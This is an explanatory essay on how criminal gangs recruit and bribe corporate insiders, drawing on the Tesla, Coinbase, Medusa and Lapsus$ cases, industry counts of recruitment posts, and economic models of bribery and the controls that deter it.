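The complaint describes Exploit as a program, but Kriuchkov probably meant exploit.in, a Russian-language cybercrime forum. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied 491 of the forum's discussion threads about tools that hide malware from antivirus software. They found that the trade relied on escrow, guarantors, security deposits and members' reputations. Some members offered to put a developer's first month's salary in escrow. Regular traders can judge which go-betweens are honest, and a go-between who cheats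 them loses future business. The Tesla employee would have been a newcomer trusting a stranger whose regular customers were criminals like Kriuchkov's associates. The employee also wouldn't have known how to withdraw the money, because the associate said the gang would explain that afterwards.

The employee suggested instead that the gang send $50,000 to Kriuchkov, who could turn it into cash. The associate agreed, but said that Kriuchkov would hand over the cash only when the job was finished. This would have proved that the gang had $50,000, but Kriuchkov could still have left with it.

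On 18 August Kriuchkov said the gang still refused to pay in advance, and offered to make a video with the employee in which he would promise the $1 million. He presented the video as a kind of contract, which would have had value because it was evidence of a crime. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) argue that wrongdoers can make themselves trustworthy by sharing evidence of their own offences, because each partner can then denounce the other. An article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police force, compares such guarantees to hostages and notes that the alternative, violence, is costly and attracts attention.

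The video would have given the employee little leverage, though. Kriuchkov was about to go home to Russia, where American police couldn't easily reach him, while the employee, who would have appeared in the same video, would have stayed in Nevada. The video also wouldn't have put any pressure on the people who controlled the money.

The next day, Kriuchkov said the gang would send an advance worth between $8,500 and $11,000 in Bitcoin, because the employee wasn't happy. This was about a fifth of what the employee had asked for and about 1% of the full price, so the gang would have lost little if the employee had vanished. The advance would also have given the gang some of the leverage the employee had talked about, since someone who has taken a bribe has more to fear from the police. Kriuchkov started to set up a Bitcoin wallet on the employee's phone. On the FBI's instructions, the employee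 stopped him so that the bureau could create the wallet and have access to it.

The advance never came. At their last meeting, on 21 August, Kriuchkov said the project was delayed and the gang would not send money yet, because it was busy finishing another job that should pay well. He gave the employee a phone to keep in airplane mode until someone called "Kisa" sent a smiley face on WhatsApp. The employee was to do nothing until the Bitcoin arrived. When asked on speakerphone when that would be, another associate said it was a question for "Pasha".

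Ritter, Bajak and Sonner write in *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla* that the court records were unclear on whether any money changed hands. Finfrock said that, to the best of his knowledge, none did.

### Arrest and sentence

According to Cimpanu's *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty*, an FBI agent phoned Kriuchkov on 21 August and told him he was under investigation. Kriuchkov drove overnight to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket. Agents arrested him there on 22 August.

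He first pleaded not guilty. On 18 March 2021 he changed his plea and admitted a single charge of conspiring to damage a protected computer on purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, but the plea agreement set a range of four to ten months. On 24 May Judge Miranda Du sentenced him to ten months, nearly all of which he had already served. The Associated Press reported that he also had to pay about $14,825 for the time Tesla spent investigating and would stay in custody until he left the country. He faced three years of supervision if he remained or came back. Prosecutors charged none of his associates.

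Finfrock attributed Kriuchkov's light sentence to how quickly the offer was reported. Tesla lost almost nothing, so prosecutors had little damage to show the judge. Carter, who sold SIM swaps from an AT&T store, received a sentence six months longer than Kriuchkov's.

### Why the plan failed

The plan failed because the employee reported it, probably the morning after hearing it. The FBI listened to all the bargaining that followed, so none of the proposed guarantees could have made the plan work.

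Hughes wrote that the employee acted out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and neither asked for nor received any payment or help with immigration. Finfrock gave much of the credit to Tesla's training, which had told staff to report this sort of approach. He helped run the programme, so he had a reason to think well of it, but he also said that the company had been lucky in its employee. Most employees in MITRE's experiment stayed silent. Tesla was also lucky that the manager and the security officer took the report seriously, because they could easily have dismissed a story about a Russian offering half a million dollars.

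Kriuchkov's approach made the employee more likely to report him. He described the whole plan and named earlier victims in their first conversation about business. By then the employee had accepted some free meals and a trip to a lake, and had done nothing that would be embarrassing to admit. A recruiter who first gets an insider to do a small improper favour has some hold over them before asking for a large one. The complaint also doesn't mention any sign that the employee was in debt or disliked the company.

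Travelling to Nevada also put Kriuchkov within reach of American police. Ritter and colleagues quoted two security experts who found this strange. Charles Carmakal, of the security company FireEye, said the gang could have attacked from thousands of miles away. Brett Callow, of the antivirus company Emsisoft, thought the risk might mean that this was an intelligence operation, or just that criminals had taken a gamble. Prosecutors never alleged a link to the Russian government. The trouble over an advance of about $10,000 seems more typical of a gang than a state, and Finfrock also thought the plotters were more likely to be criminals whom the Russian authorities ignored.

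The plan might have failed even if the employee had been willing. The gang still had to prepare the malware, and an employee who insisted on the advance would have had to wait for it.

### The claim of earlier successes

Kriuchkov told the employee that the gang had done this several times, with an insider at each company. He said the oldest case was three and a half years old and that the insider still worked there. He also said he had worked on two of these projects himself. If he was telling the truth, several companies never found out that an employee had helped to extort them.

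Kriuchkov had an obvious reason to say so, because the employee was afraid of getting caught. Finfrock couldn't tell whether this was the gang's first attempt or its twentieth. Kriuchkov asked the employee not to tell his associate that he had named other victims. He may have given real names that he should have kept secret, or invented ones that the associate might have contradicted. He also admitted that one project had failed because of its insider. Someone trying to persuade the employee might have left that out, but Kriuchkov said it while warning that the gang could drop the Tesla project too.

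Kriuchkov's claim of earlier successes remains unproven. I think the confusion over payment would count against him if he hadn't also said that the gang never paid in advance, which earlier insiders may have accepted. The complaint doesn't name any earlier victim. Behr, a technology journalist, reported that Kriuchkov claimed to have extracted $4.5 million from the travel company CWT, but the complaint mentions neither the company nor that figure.

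The failed offer at Tesla is also poor evidence that such offers usually fail, since the public knows about it only because the employee reported it. If the employee had accepted and opened the attachment, Tesla might have recorded one more victim of a phishing email. Finfrock suspects that insiders help with most ransomware attacks, though he said that his own experience biases him. Callow told the Associated Press, in *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021), that most hackers get in over the internet. Neither gave a count. The case also doesn't show whether Tesla's technical defences would have stopped the malware, since nobody ran it, or whether a colleague with large debts would have accepted the same offer.

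## Gangs that advertise for insiders

Kriuchkov's gang made its offer to one person, and the plan failed when that person reported it. A gang can instead make the same offer to thousands of people and wait for someone to answer. Several extortion gangs have done this since 2021, using email, ransom notes and Telegram, a messaging app where anyone can run a public channel.

### From private messages to public posts

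In August 2021 the email-security company Abnormal Security found messages offering employees $1 million in Bitcoin, or 40% of an expected $2.5 million ransom, to install ransomware at work. Its researchers replied, posing as a willing employee. The sender, a man in Nigeria, had collected addresses from LinkedIn and had tried ordinary phishing first. When the researchers said their invented company had annual revenue of $50 million, he cut the expected ransom to as little as $120,000, 40% of which is $48,000. He could make the offer without having any money, because he would owe the employee a share only if the victim paid.

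That summer, software from LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, began replacing the wallpaper on encrypted computers with a notice promising "millions of dollars" for company logins or other inside help. Staff at these companies had little left to sell because LockBit had already encrypted their systems, but the notice could also reach outside IT contractors who came to repair the damage and had logins at other companies.

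Lapsus$ was a group that stole companies' data and threatened to publish it. On 10 March 2022 it posted on its public Telegram channel that it was recruiting employees of phone companies, large software and games companies, call centres and web hosts. The post named AT&T, Microsoft and Apple among its examples. Lapsus$ said it wanted employees to give it remote access to the network, through the same tools that staff use to work from home, rather than data.

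This left the insider with very little to do. An employee who hands over a remote login doesn't have to find files and copy them out, because the gang can do that. In the company's logs, the gang's activity would look like an employee working from home.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and company security experts, questioned nearly 40 organisations and individuals about Lapsus$ and similar groups. According to its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them juveniles. The group also had tens of thousands of Telegram followers, whom it polled on which company to attack next. Across the groups the Board studied, some employees and contractors took money to hand over their logins, approve login prompts that the attackers had triggered, or carry out the attackers'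 requests themselves.

The Board reported that Lapsus$ offered phone-company staff as much as $20,000 a week for SIM swaps, but didn't establish that anyone was paid. At the prices Carter charged in Portland, $20,000 would have bought 10 to 20 swaps. Lapsus$ could also get swaps without bribes, for example by taking over the accounts of phone-company employees. It once tried to use a carrier's internal tools to reach the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. This is some evidence that the account locks carriers now offer to ordinary customers are useful.

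An advertisement reaches people the gang has never heard of, and the willing ones identify themselves. An employee who ignores a Telegram post also has less to report than one whom a recruiter has approached in person. But the police and the target companies can read the post too, and the gang can't tell whether a reply comes from a corrupt employee or from a researcher posing as one, like Abnormal's.

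### The offer to a BBC reporter

Gangs also still approach people privately. In July 2025 a stranger contacted Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on the encrypted messaging app Signal and offered him 15% of any ransom for access to his PC. Tidy took advice from a senior editor and played along, as he described in *'You'll never need to work again'*. The stranger, who went by "Syndicate" or "Syn", claimed to be the "reach out manager" for Medusa, a ransomware gang that American authorities blamed for attacks on more than 300 victims.

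The reporter said he might be interested and asked how it would work. Syn explained that the reporter would hand over his login details and security code, and raised the reporter's share to 25%. The gang raised its offer when the approach seemed to be working, although the security company NCC Group wrote in its *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026) that it did so when the first approach failed.

Syn said the gang would demand 1% of the BBC's revenue. The BBC takes in nearly £6 billion a year, so the reporter's quarter would have been worth about £15 million. When the reporter asked how he could trust the gang, Syn proposed a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then about $55,000, arranged through a cybercrime forum. That was roughly 0.3% of his promised share. The advance that Kriuchkov's gang offered but never sent was about 1% of the promised payment.

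NCC Group argued that well-resourced gangs such as Medusa can afford to tempt insiders and that smaller ones often can't. This is plausible for deposits and fixed fees, but the Nigerian sender's emails show that anyone can offer a percentage.

Medusa's recruiter, Syn, had done little research. Syn wrongly assumed that the reporter had high-level access to the BBC's systems, and may not have realised that he was a journalist. Syn asked him many questions about the network and sent code for him to run on his work laptop. When he stalled, Syn set a deadline of midnight on Monday.

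Then his phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Attackers trigger these requests by repeatedly trying to log in or reset a password, hoping the owner will eventually press "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. If he had accepted one, the gang would have got in. The BBC's security team disconnected him from all its systems as a precaution. That evening the gang apologised, said it had been testing the login page and told him the deal was still open. After he ignored the gang for a few days, it deleted its Signal account.

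The gang would have got the same access whether the reporter took a bribe or tapped the wrong button. An employee who starts to negotiate therefore runs a risk even without agreeing to anything, because the gang now knows the employee has an account worth attacking.

Syn also said that insiders had helped Medusa attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency-services provider. Kriuchkov made similar claims when he tried to recruit a Tesla employee, and both men had the same reason to exaggerate.

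### Counting the advertisements

Several security companies watch the forums and channels where criminals look for insiders. Their counts differ enormously.

The security company Intel 471 collected 85 records from criminal forums, messaging platforms and other marketplaces for a 2026 study, *Insiders for Hire*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, reported that 45 were attempts to recruit, 15 were claims to have inside capability, and 12 were advertisements for services that supposedly relied on an insider. The rest included offers of access or data, a guide to recruiting and a complaint.

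Intel 471 separately counted 41 insider-related posts in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. The writer was looking for an insider in 19 of them and claimed to have one already in 14. In three others the writer claimed inside access, and in another three, inside data. Only two posts came from people who said they were insiders themselves.

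BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports that in 12 months the security company NordStellar found 25 posts seeking insiders on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. But Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) put the total for October 2026 alone at 9,731 posts by 1,984 authors.

| Company | Period | Count | What it counted |
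|---|---|---|---|
| NordStellar | 12 months | 25 | Unique dark-web posts seeking insiders |
| Intel 471 | 2025 | 41 | Posts seeking, offering or claiming insiders |
| Intel 471 | 2026 study | 85 | Records of recruitment, claims, services and related material |
| Flashpoint | October 2026 | 927 | Unique posts, out of 9,731 in total |

Even after removing repeats, Flashpoint found more than 20 times as many posts in one month as Intel 471 found in a year, probably because they counted different things. Flashpoint's software monitors thousands of forums, marketplaces and chat networks, and most of the posts it found were in English-language Telegram channels, many of them about fairly ordinary fraud. Its total also includes general discussion of insiders. Its analysts listed only 15 notable recruitment and advertising posts for October.

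The raw number of posts is a poor measure of how many people are advertising, because each unique post appeared about ten times on average. In a busy month, a few people may just have pasted the same message into more channels. Flashpoint's analysts also couldn't verify that the offers were genuine, and some of the people who claim to have an insider are presumably trying to cheat other criminals.

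The counts could also be too low. Intel 471 noted that much recruitment moves to private channels, where outside observers can't see it. None of these companies would have known about the offer to the BBC reporter if he hadn't written about it.

The companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Flashpoint, for example, sells the monitoring service that produced its figures. That is a reason to be careful with claims that the market is booming, though not to think Flashpoint invented the posts.

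The studies are more useful for showing what the advertisers want. Phone companies rank high in both Flashpoint's and Intel 471's figures, so criminals evidently still want help with SIM swaps. Retail ranked first in Flashpoint's data, with 192 unique posts, while transport ranked first in Intel 471's, with 19 of 85 records. Because the samples differ so much, neither ranking shows where insiders are most often corrupt.

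### Brokers and prices

TrendAI's 2026 study *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* draws on two years of monitoring forums and Telegram channels. It describes an organised market in which brokers find insiders for buyers, guarantors provide escrow, and people earn bonuses for referring others. Escrow addresses the problem that Kriuchkov and the Tesla employee argued about for two weeks. A referral bonus pays an insider to recruit another, as White allegedly recruited Jack at AT&T.

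TrendAI concluded that the most valuable insiders have authority as well as access. For example, online marketplaces rely on a parcel carrier's tracking records to decide who gets paid. An employee who records a parcel as delivered when it wasn't can release a payment to a dishonest seller, and one who falsely records it as returned can get a dishonest buyer a refund. An outsider who breaks into the network might be able to read these records, but an employee can make a convincing false entry because updating them is part of the job.

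TrendAI also expects criminals to look for more insiders at AI companies, which hold valuable models and training data. Lapsus$ was already targeting software companies in 2022.

*Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, from Check Point, another security company, puts the typical reward at $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access or specific information. Phone-company staff could supposedly get $10,000 to $15,000 for help with SIM swaps, and logistics workers $500 to $5,000. Insiders at Russian tax offices could get $1,000 a week. Check Point didn't state how many advertisements it had read or how it chose them, so these figures are examples rather than averages.

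ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* quoted further prices from TrendAI's study. One buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. Getting a social media company to lift a ban on an account cost the customer between $1,000 and $7,000, and the insider may get only part of that.

The advertised prices for SIM swaps are much higher than those in the court cases, where nobody is known to have received more than $2,000 a swap. Prices may have risen since, and an offer of $15,000 may cover several swaps or a very rich victim. But advertisers also have a reason to name a large sum, since they can bargain it down once someone replies, or not pay at all. Court records are a better guide to what insiders earn, even though they cover only those who got caught.

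### Coinbase's support agents

In the most expensive known case of recent years, criminals paid support agents outside the United States to copy customers' records from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. The agents, who worked for outside companies Coinbase had hired to answer customers' questions, were low-paid and couldn't move any money.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), the agents copied names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, account data, the last four digits of social security numbers and partial bank account numbers. They didn't get passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, so the criminals couldn't empty the accounts directly. Instead, the criminals phoned customers, pretended to be Coinbase staff and recited the customers' own details to sound convincing.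 They persuaded some customers to transfer their cryptocurrency.

The case shows a limit to TrendAI's point about authority. The agents needed only access, because the criminals could deceive the customers, who had the authority to move the money, into moving it themselves.

In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million in Bitcoin to withhold the data. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reported that the theft affected more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) put the expense for that quarter at $307 million, including customer reimbursements and legal costs.

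In the months before the blackmail email, Coinbase's monitoring had detected some support agents opening records without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It apparently realized that they were part of one campaign only after the email arrived.

Many of the details concern TaskUs, an American outsourcing company with a service centre in Indore, India. Its workers there earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source who spoke to Weiss and Roberts. A lawsuit on behalf of customers alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of a customer's account. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the lawsuit also claims that one employee sometimes took 200 pictures in a day. At the alleged price, the employee would have earned about $40,000 on such a day, or five to seven years' wages.

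Photographing a screen with a phone is harder to detect than copying files, because no file leaves the company's network. Security software can still detect that a support agent has opened an unusual number of accounts, which seems to be how Coinbase caught some of its agents.

The alleged payments are hard to reconcile. According to The Shib Daily's *Coinbase Data Breach* (2025), the lawsuit alleges that the bribes totaled more than $500,000. At $200 each, $500,000 would pay for 2,500 pictures, yet the employee's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. Perhaps some pictures showed several customers, the criminals paid for only some of the pictures, or the true total was well above $500,000. If the $500,000 figure is roughly right, the bribes came to less than 0.2% of what Coinbase spent in one quarter. Nobody has published how much the criminals made.

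The lawsuit also alleges that the employee and an accomplice began recruiting colleagues in September 2024, and that team leaders and managers took part. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two employees who had stolen data. It still laid off 226 people at Indore in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it did so because it couldn't tell who was involved.

Someone who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that the criminals belonged to "the Comm", a loose network of mostly young English speakers. The name is short for "the Community", but the network is much broader than the SIM-swapping group that prosecutors charged in 2019. This person said one team bribed the agents and passed the data to others who were good at deceiving customers, and that they agreed to split the proceeds. Another source said the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

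On 26 December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad, India, had arrested a former customer service agent, and promised there were "more still to come" (The Week, 2025). His post didn't name the agent or the agent's employer. Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) also reported the arrest.

### A bank-software worker and a security company

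A case in Brazil involved a much smaller bribe and another very large loss. In July 2025, police in São Paulo arrested an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment system. Police said a man who already knew where he worked approached him outside a bar. The worker sold his login for 5,000 reais and later received another 10,000 for running commands on the company's system, about $2,700 in all. Tidy reported that police linked the sale to a $100 million loss for the banking victim.

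If these figures are right, the thieves stole more than 35,000 times what they paid him. Fahd's bribes at AT&T were also small beside the damage, but they came to about 0.5% of the company's loss. The worker may not have known how much money his login could be used to move. He also had no way to compare offers, and an employee selling a login for the first time doesn't know what it is worth to the buyer.

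The security company CrowdStrike caught its insider earlier. In November 2025 hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted pictures of an employee's screen on Telegram. CrowdStrike said it had fired an insider the month before for sharing such pictures, and that nobody had breached its systems. The hackers said they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access to the network and had received data that would let them log in as the employee, but that CrowdStrike had already closed the account. It isn't clear whether they paid.

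CrowdStrike's business is detecting intruders, so its success may not be typical. But the case shows that an insider can accept an offer and still be of little use to the recruiter. As at Coinbase, photographing a screen was easy, but getting lasting access unnoticed was harder.

None of these three recruitments is known to have started with a public advertisement. The Brazilian worker met his recruiter in person, and TaskUs employees allegedly recruited one another. Check Point found advertisements for insiders at Coinbase, but nobody has shown that anyone was recruited through them.

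### How many employees say yes

Advertisements are decent evidence of which jobs criminals need an insider to do, since someone who offers to pay for a SIM swap or a false delivery scan presumably finds it hard to get one from outside. Employers can use the posts as a rough list of those jobs. The posts are much weaker evidence of how many insiders accept, because a gang that posts the same request every week may be recruiting steadily or getting no replies at all.

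The posts that offer insiders don't show how many employees gangs recruit. Only two of the 41 posts Intel 471 recorded in 2025 came from self-declared insiders, but a sensible employee would answer an advertisement privately instead of posting their own. Fourteen posts came from people who claimed to have an insider, and some of them may have been lying or selling the same insider's help to several buyers.

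A survey by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, comes closer to measuring willingness. In it, 13% of respondents said that in the past year they had sold their company login to a former colleague *or knew someone who had*. Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) wrongly describes all of them as sellers in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins* repeats the mistake in its headline and first sentence, and gives the correct result only further down.

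If ten people know about each sale, 13% of workers could answer yes when only a little over 1% had sold anything. The question was also about sales to former colleagues, and an employee who would sell a login to one might well refuse a ransomware gang.

Cifas also found that 13% of respondents thought such a sale justifiable, while 75% thought it completely unjustified. Among business owners, 81% called it justifiable. The last figure is hard to believe. The survey covered 2,000 employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff, so it probably included very few owners, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly.

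Even so, the survey suggests that willing employees aren't extremely rare. If 1% of a company's 10,000 staff were willing, it would have 100 potential sellers, and a gang may need only one to get a remote login. It is still unknown how many would accept a real offer, and investigations don't always establish how many did. At TaskUs, for example, the company counted two thieves, while the customers' lawyers allege a conspiracy that included managers.

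## When a bribe pays, and what stops it

A simple model shows what an employee's decision to take a bribe depends on. Suppose a recruiter offers an employee a bribe b, and the employee believes with probability q that the money will arrive. The employee also sees a probability p of getting caught, which would mean losing a job worth W and suffering a penalty F, such as a fine or time in prison. Finally, m is the employee's unwillingness to betray the employer, measured as the payment it would take to overcome it if there were no chance of getting caught. The employee accepts when

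q × b > p × (W + F) + m

W counts only how much better the job is than whatever the employee could get after being fired, added up over the time they would have stayed. Putting a dollar value on prison or loyalty is crude. All the terms are the employee's own estimates, so a clerk who wrongly thinks nobody checks the logs has a low p.

### Two worked examples

The inputs in this table are illustrative and don't come from any case.

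| | Support agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting caught, p | 10% | 20% |
| Value of the job, W | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Penalty, F | $8,000 | $600,000 |
| Unwillingness, m | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Belief that the money will arrive, q | 50% | 50% |
| Expected cost of getting caught, p × (W + F) | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| **Offer must exceed** | **$4,000** | **$600,000** |

The engineer costs 150 times as much to bribe as the support agent, but the engineer's access may not be worth that much more to a criminal. If both can open the same customer records, a recruiter will approach the support agent.

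Paying the support agent better doesn't help much. If the employer makes the job worth $10,000 more, the smallest bribe the agent will accept rises by only $2,000, because the agent expects only a 10% chance of losing the job. Raising the chance of getting caught from 10% to 50% would triple the price to $12,000. The recruiter can lower the price by convincing the agent that the money will come. An agent who is certain of being paid will accept anything over $2,000. This is one reason for recruiters to pay in small instalments, such as the $200 a picture alleged in the Coinbase lawsuit.

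### Paying people enough to stay honest

The model adapts one by Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They asked how much a government would have to pay police officers and other enforcers to make them refuse bribes. An honest officer earns the wage w. A corrupt one earns w plus the bribe if nobody notices, but falls back on an outside wage v if caught. The two choices are equally good, as the economist Olken (2017) shows in *Corruption Lecture*, when

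w − v = ((1 − p) / p) × b

So if the government catches half of all corrupt officers, it has to pay each officer a premium equal to the bribe. If it catches one in ten, the premium has to be nine times the bribe, and if it catches one in a hundred, 99 times. An employer that rarely catches anyone therefore can't realistically prevent bribery by raising wages.

In this version, the officer loses the bribe when caught and has no conscience. *Corruption in Developing Countries*, a research review by Olken and Pande (2012), adds a "dishonesty cost" that has the same role as m.

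Becker and Stigler also suggested recovering the cost of the premium by charging people a fee for the job. Olken objects that large fees would encourage the state to fire workers without cause, presumably so it could sell their jobs again. Company shares work in a similar way when an employee forfeits them on dismissal, and they are part of why W is so large for a well-paid engineer.

The chance of getting caught also depends on colleagues. Olken gives an example in which this chance equals the share of staff who are honest. When 10% of staff are corrupt, a wage premium of about a ninth of the bribe is enough to keep the next person honest, but when 90% are corrupt, the premium has to be nine times the bribe. So the same office could stay mostly honest or mostly corrupt at the same wage, and a temporary crackdown could have a permanent effect. If team leaders at TaskUs took part in the theft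 of Coinbase data, as the lawsuit alleges and TaskUs denies, an agent there would have had much less reason to fear being reported.

### Whether the money will arrive

Neither side of a corrupt deal can enforce it in court, and employers could try to make such deals even harder to trust. Lambsdorff's *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement* (2010) proposes this as an alternative to heavy penalties. The state would punish officials only mildly for taking a bribe upfront and let them keep the money, so a briber who pays in advance would have to worry that the official will take the money and do nothing. Kriuchkov's gang already had that worry about the Tesla employee, and it never sent its advance.

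But people sometimes keep corrupt bargains that nobody can enforce. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) had pairs of players act as a briber and a public official. Reciprocity was enough to establish a bribery relationship, and whether the deal harmed other people made no apparent difference. The result suggests that an employer shouldn't count on distrust between briber and insider to protect it, though the laboratory stakes were too small to show that a clerk would trust a ransomware gang.

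### Motives other than money

In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney (2014) traces the CIA's four headings (money, ideology, coercion and ego) to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Payne and Mienie (2023) add grievance. Taylor and Snow instead list money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation (trying to win someone's favour).

These motives fit into the model, but they can change the result completely. If someone hates the employer or believes in the other side's cause, m may be negative, and they might act without being paid. Blackmail adds a penalty for refusing, so the recruiter may not need to offer money then either.

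There is good evidence that people often spy without being paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Changing Face* (2008) summarises a US Defense Department study of Americans who spied against their country. Of those active since 1990, two thirds had volunteered and 80% received no payment. The Washington Times (2008) reported from the same study that 17 of the 37 spies since 1990 acted mainly or only out of ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause, and ten acted for money. Only about seven of the 37 were paid, so some of those ten must have received nothing. Before 1990, money was the more common motive, by 77 to 22.

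A spy's motive is often hard to identify. Payne and Mienie use Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, as an example of grievance, because he felt he had been denied a promotion he deserved. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in a CIA journal, lists him among spies who said they acted out of ideology. The American government guide *Treason 101* suggests that even among people who spy for money, many have emotional needs more pressing than their financial ones, and value money as a sign of success or power.

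Burkett objects to the money-only account mainly because it leads recruiters to misread people. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer, sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s to support a wife and a mistress, but he was also attached to his American handler, who reminded him of his older brother. A handler who treats a committed spy as hired help may lose the spy's loyalty. Burkett doesn't recommend coercion either, because blackmailed people are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment.

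According to Burkett, a recruiter can also make someone more willing. Small gifts create a feeling of obligation. Someone who has handed over something harmless, such as an internal telephone directory, finds it easier to hand over something secret, partly because people like to be consistent. In the model, the recruiter lowers m before naming a price.

The first betrayal also makes the next one easier. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to make one sale for $50,000. A KGB officer, Victor Cherkashin, told him the KGB could protect him only if it knew which of its own people might report him to the CIA. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He already faced prison for the first sale, so he had little more to lose, and naming the people who could expose him may have seemed to make him safer.

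Money alone explains the phone-company clerks better than it explains spies. Burkett writes for intelligence officers, who may have months to get to know someone, whereas a SIM swapper may just message a stranger and name a price. Kriuchkov's meals and trip to Lake Tahoe look like a hurried version of what Burkett recommends.

### The recruiter's risk

The employee isn't the only one who can get caught. Suppose that each person a recruiter approaches reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that none of n people reports is

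(1 − r)^n

If each person independently has a 10% chance of reporting an approach, and the recruiter approaches ten people, there is about a 35% chance that all ten stay silent and a 65% chance that at least one reports it. If the reporting rate were 39%, the highest in MITRE's experiment, the chance that all ten stay silent would be 0.7%.

The recruiter can stop as soon as someone accepts, so they need one acceptance before anyone reports them. If 1% of employees would accept, 10% would report the message and the rest would ignore it, the recruiter has a one in eleven chance of getting an acceptance first. If the recruiter can pick out people of whom 10% would accept and only 2% would report, the chance rises to five in six.

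That is why careful recruiters find out about people first. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime predecessor of the CIA, told its officers to learn a person's interests and weaknesses, to sound them out with half-suggestions, and to leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. An employee who has heard only a vague hint has little to report. (The same instructions, which Burkett reproduces, also warned in capital letters: "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE".)

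A broker reduces the risk further by selling access to an insider who has already agreed. The buyer then doesn't have to approach anyone who might refuse, and if an employee reports the broker, the police don't necessarily learn who the buyer is. A corrupt colleague can also act as the broker, and probably knows which coworkers are short of money or angry with the boss.

A public advertisement also lowers the recruiter's risk, because honest people who see it have little to report. If a police officer or researcher replies, a recruiter who is abroad and uses a false name may lose only an account.

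### What each control changes

Most of the usual controls on insiders change one or two terms in the model.

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Higher pay, or pay the employee forfeits on dismissal | Raises W |
| Logging, and someone who reads the logs | Raises p |
| Prosecution | Raises F, and p if staff hear about it |
| Fair treatment and help with debts | Raises m |
| Training and an easy way to report approaches | Raises r |
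| Narrower permissions | Lowers the b a recruiter can afford |
| Approval by a second person | Makes the recruiter need two people |

Narrower permissions work because no sensible recruiter pays more for access than it is worth. If the support agent in the example can copy only 15 records before someone notices, and each is worth $200 to a criminal, the recruiter can't offer more than $3,000 without losing money. The agent wants over $4,000, so they can't agree on a price. This works even if the employer knows nothing about the agent's character or finances.

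Reporting looks like the easiest of these to improve, partly because informing on a briber doesn't seem to carry much stigma. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), an experiment with participants in several countries, found that people considered reporting a bribe relatively acceptable and judged taking a bribe to be worse than offering one. But approval alone isn't enough to make people report, since most of the employees in MITRE's experiment didn't.

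The best evidence on pay and monitoring comes from studies of public officials, and company staff may behave differently. Olken and Pande describe a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of a corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals, which measured corruption by the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, then rose to about 10% below their original level. Better pay for purchasing officers made no clear difference while monitoring was most intense, but was associated with lower prices once monitoring had eased. This roughly matches the model, in which pay matters most at moderate levels of monitoring, because even badly paid officers behave when they are almost sure to get caught, and well-paid officers have no reason to fear losing their jobs when nobody checks.

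Olken ran a randomised experiment on audits of village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that the government would certainly audit them, while the others faced a 4% chance. To measure theft, Olken's team dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared that with the village's accounts. About 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing in the villages with a 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19% in those certain to be audited. Other analyses of the data found a reduction of between five and nine percentage points.

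Officials who knew an audit was coming still stole 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts and badly run tenders, which would not support a prosecution. So the p that matters is the chance of being caught with enough proof for a punishment. A company that logs every action under a shared password has the same problem, because it can't prove who did what. The officials also adapted by hiring more of their relatives on audited projects.

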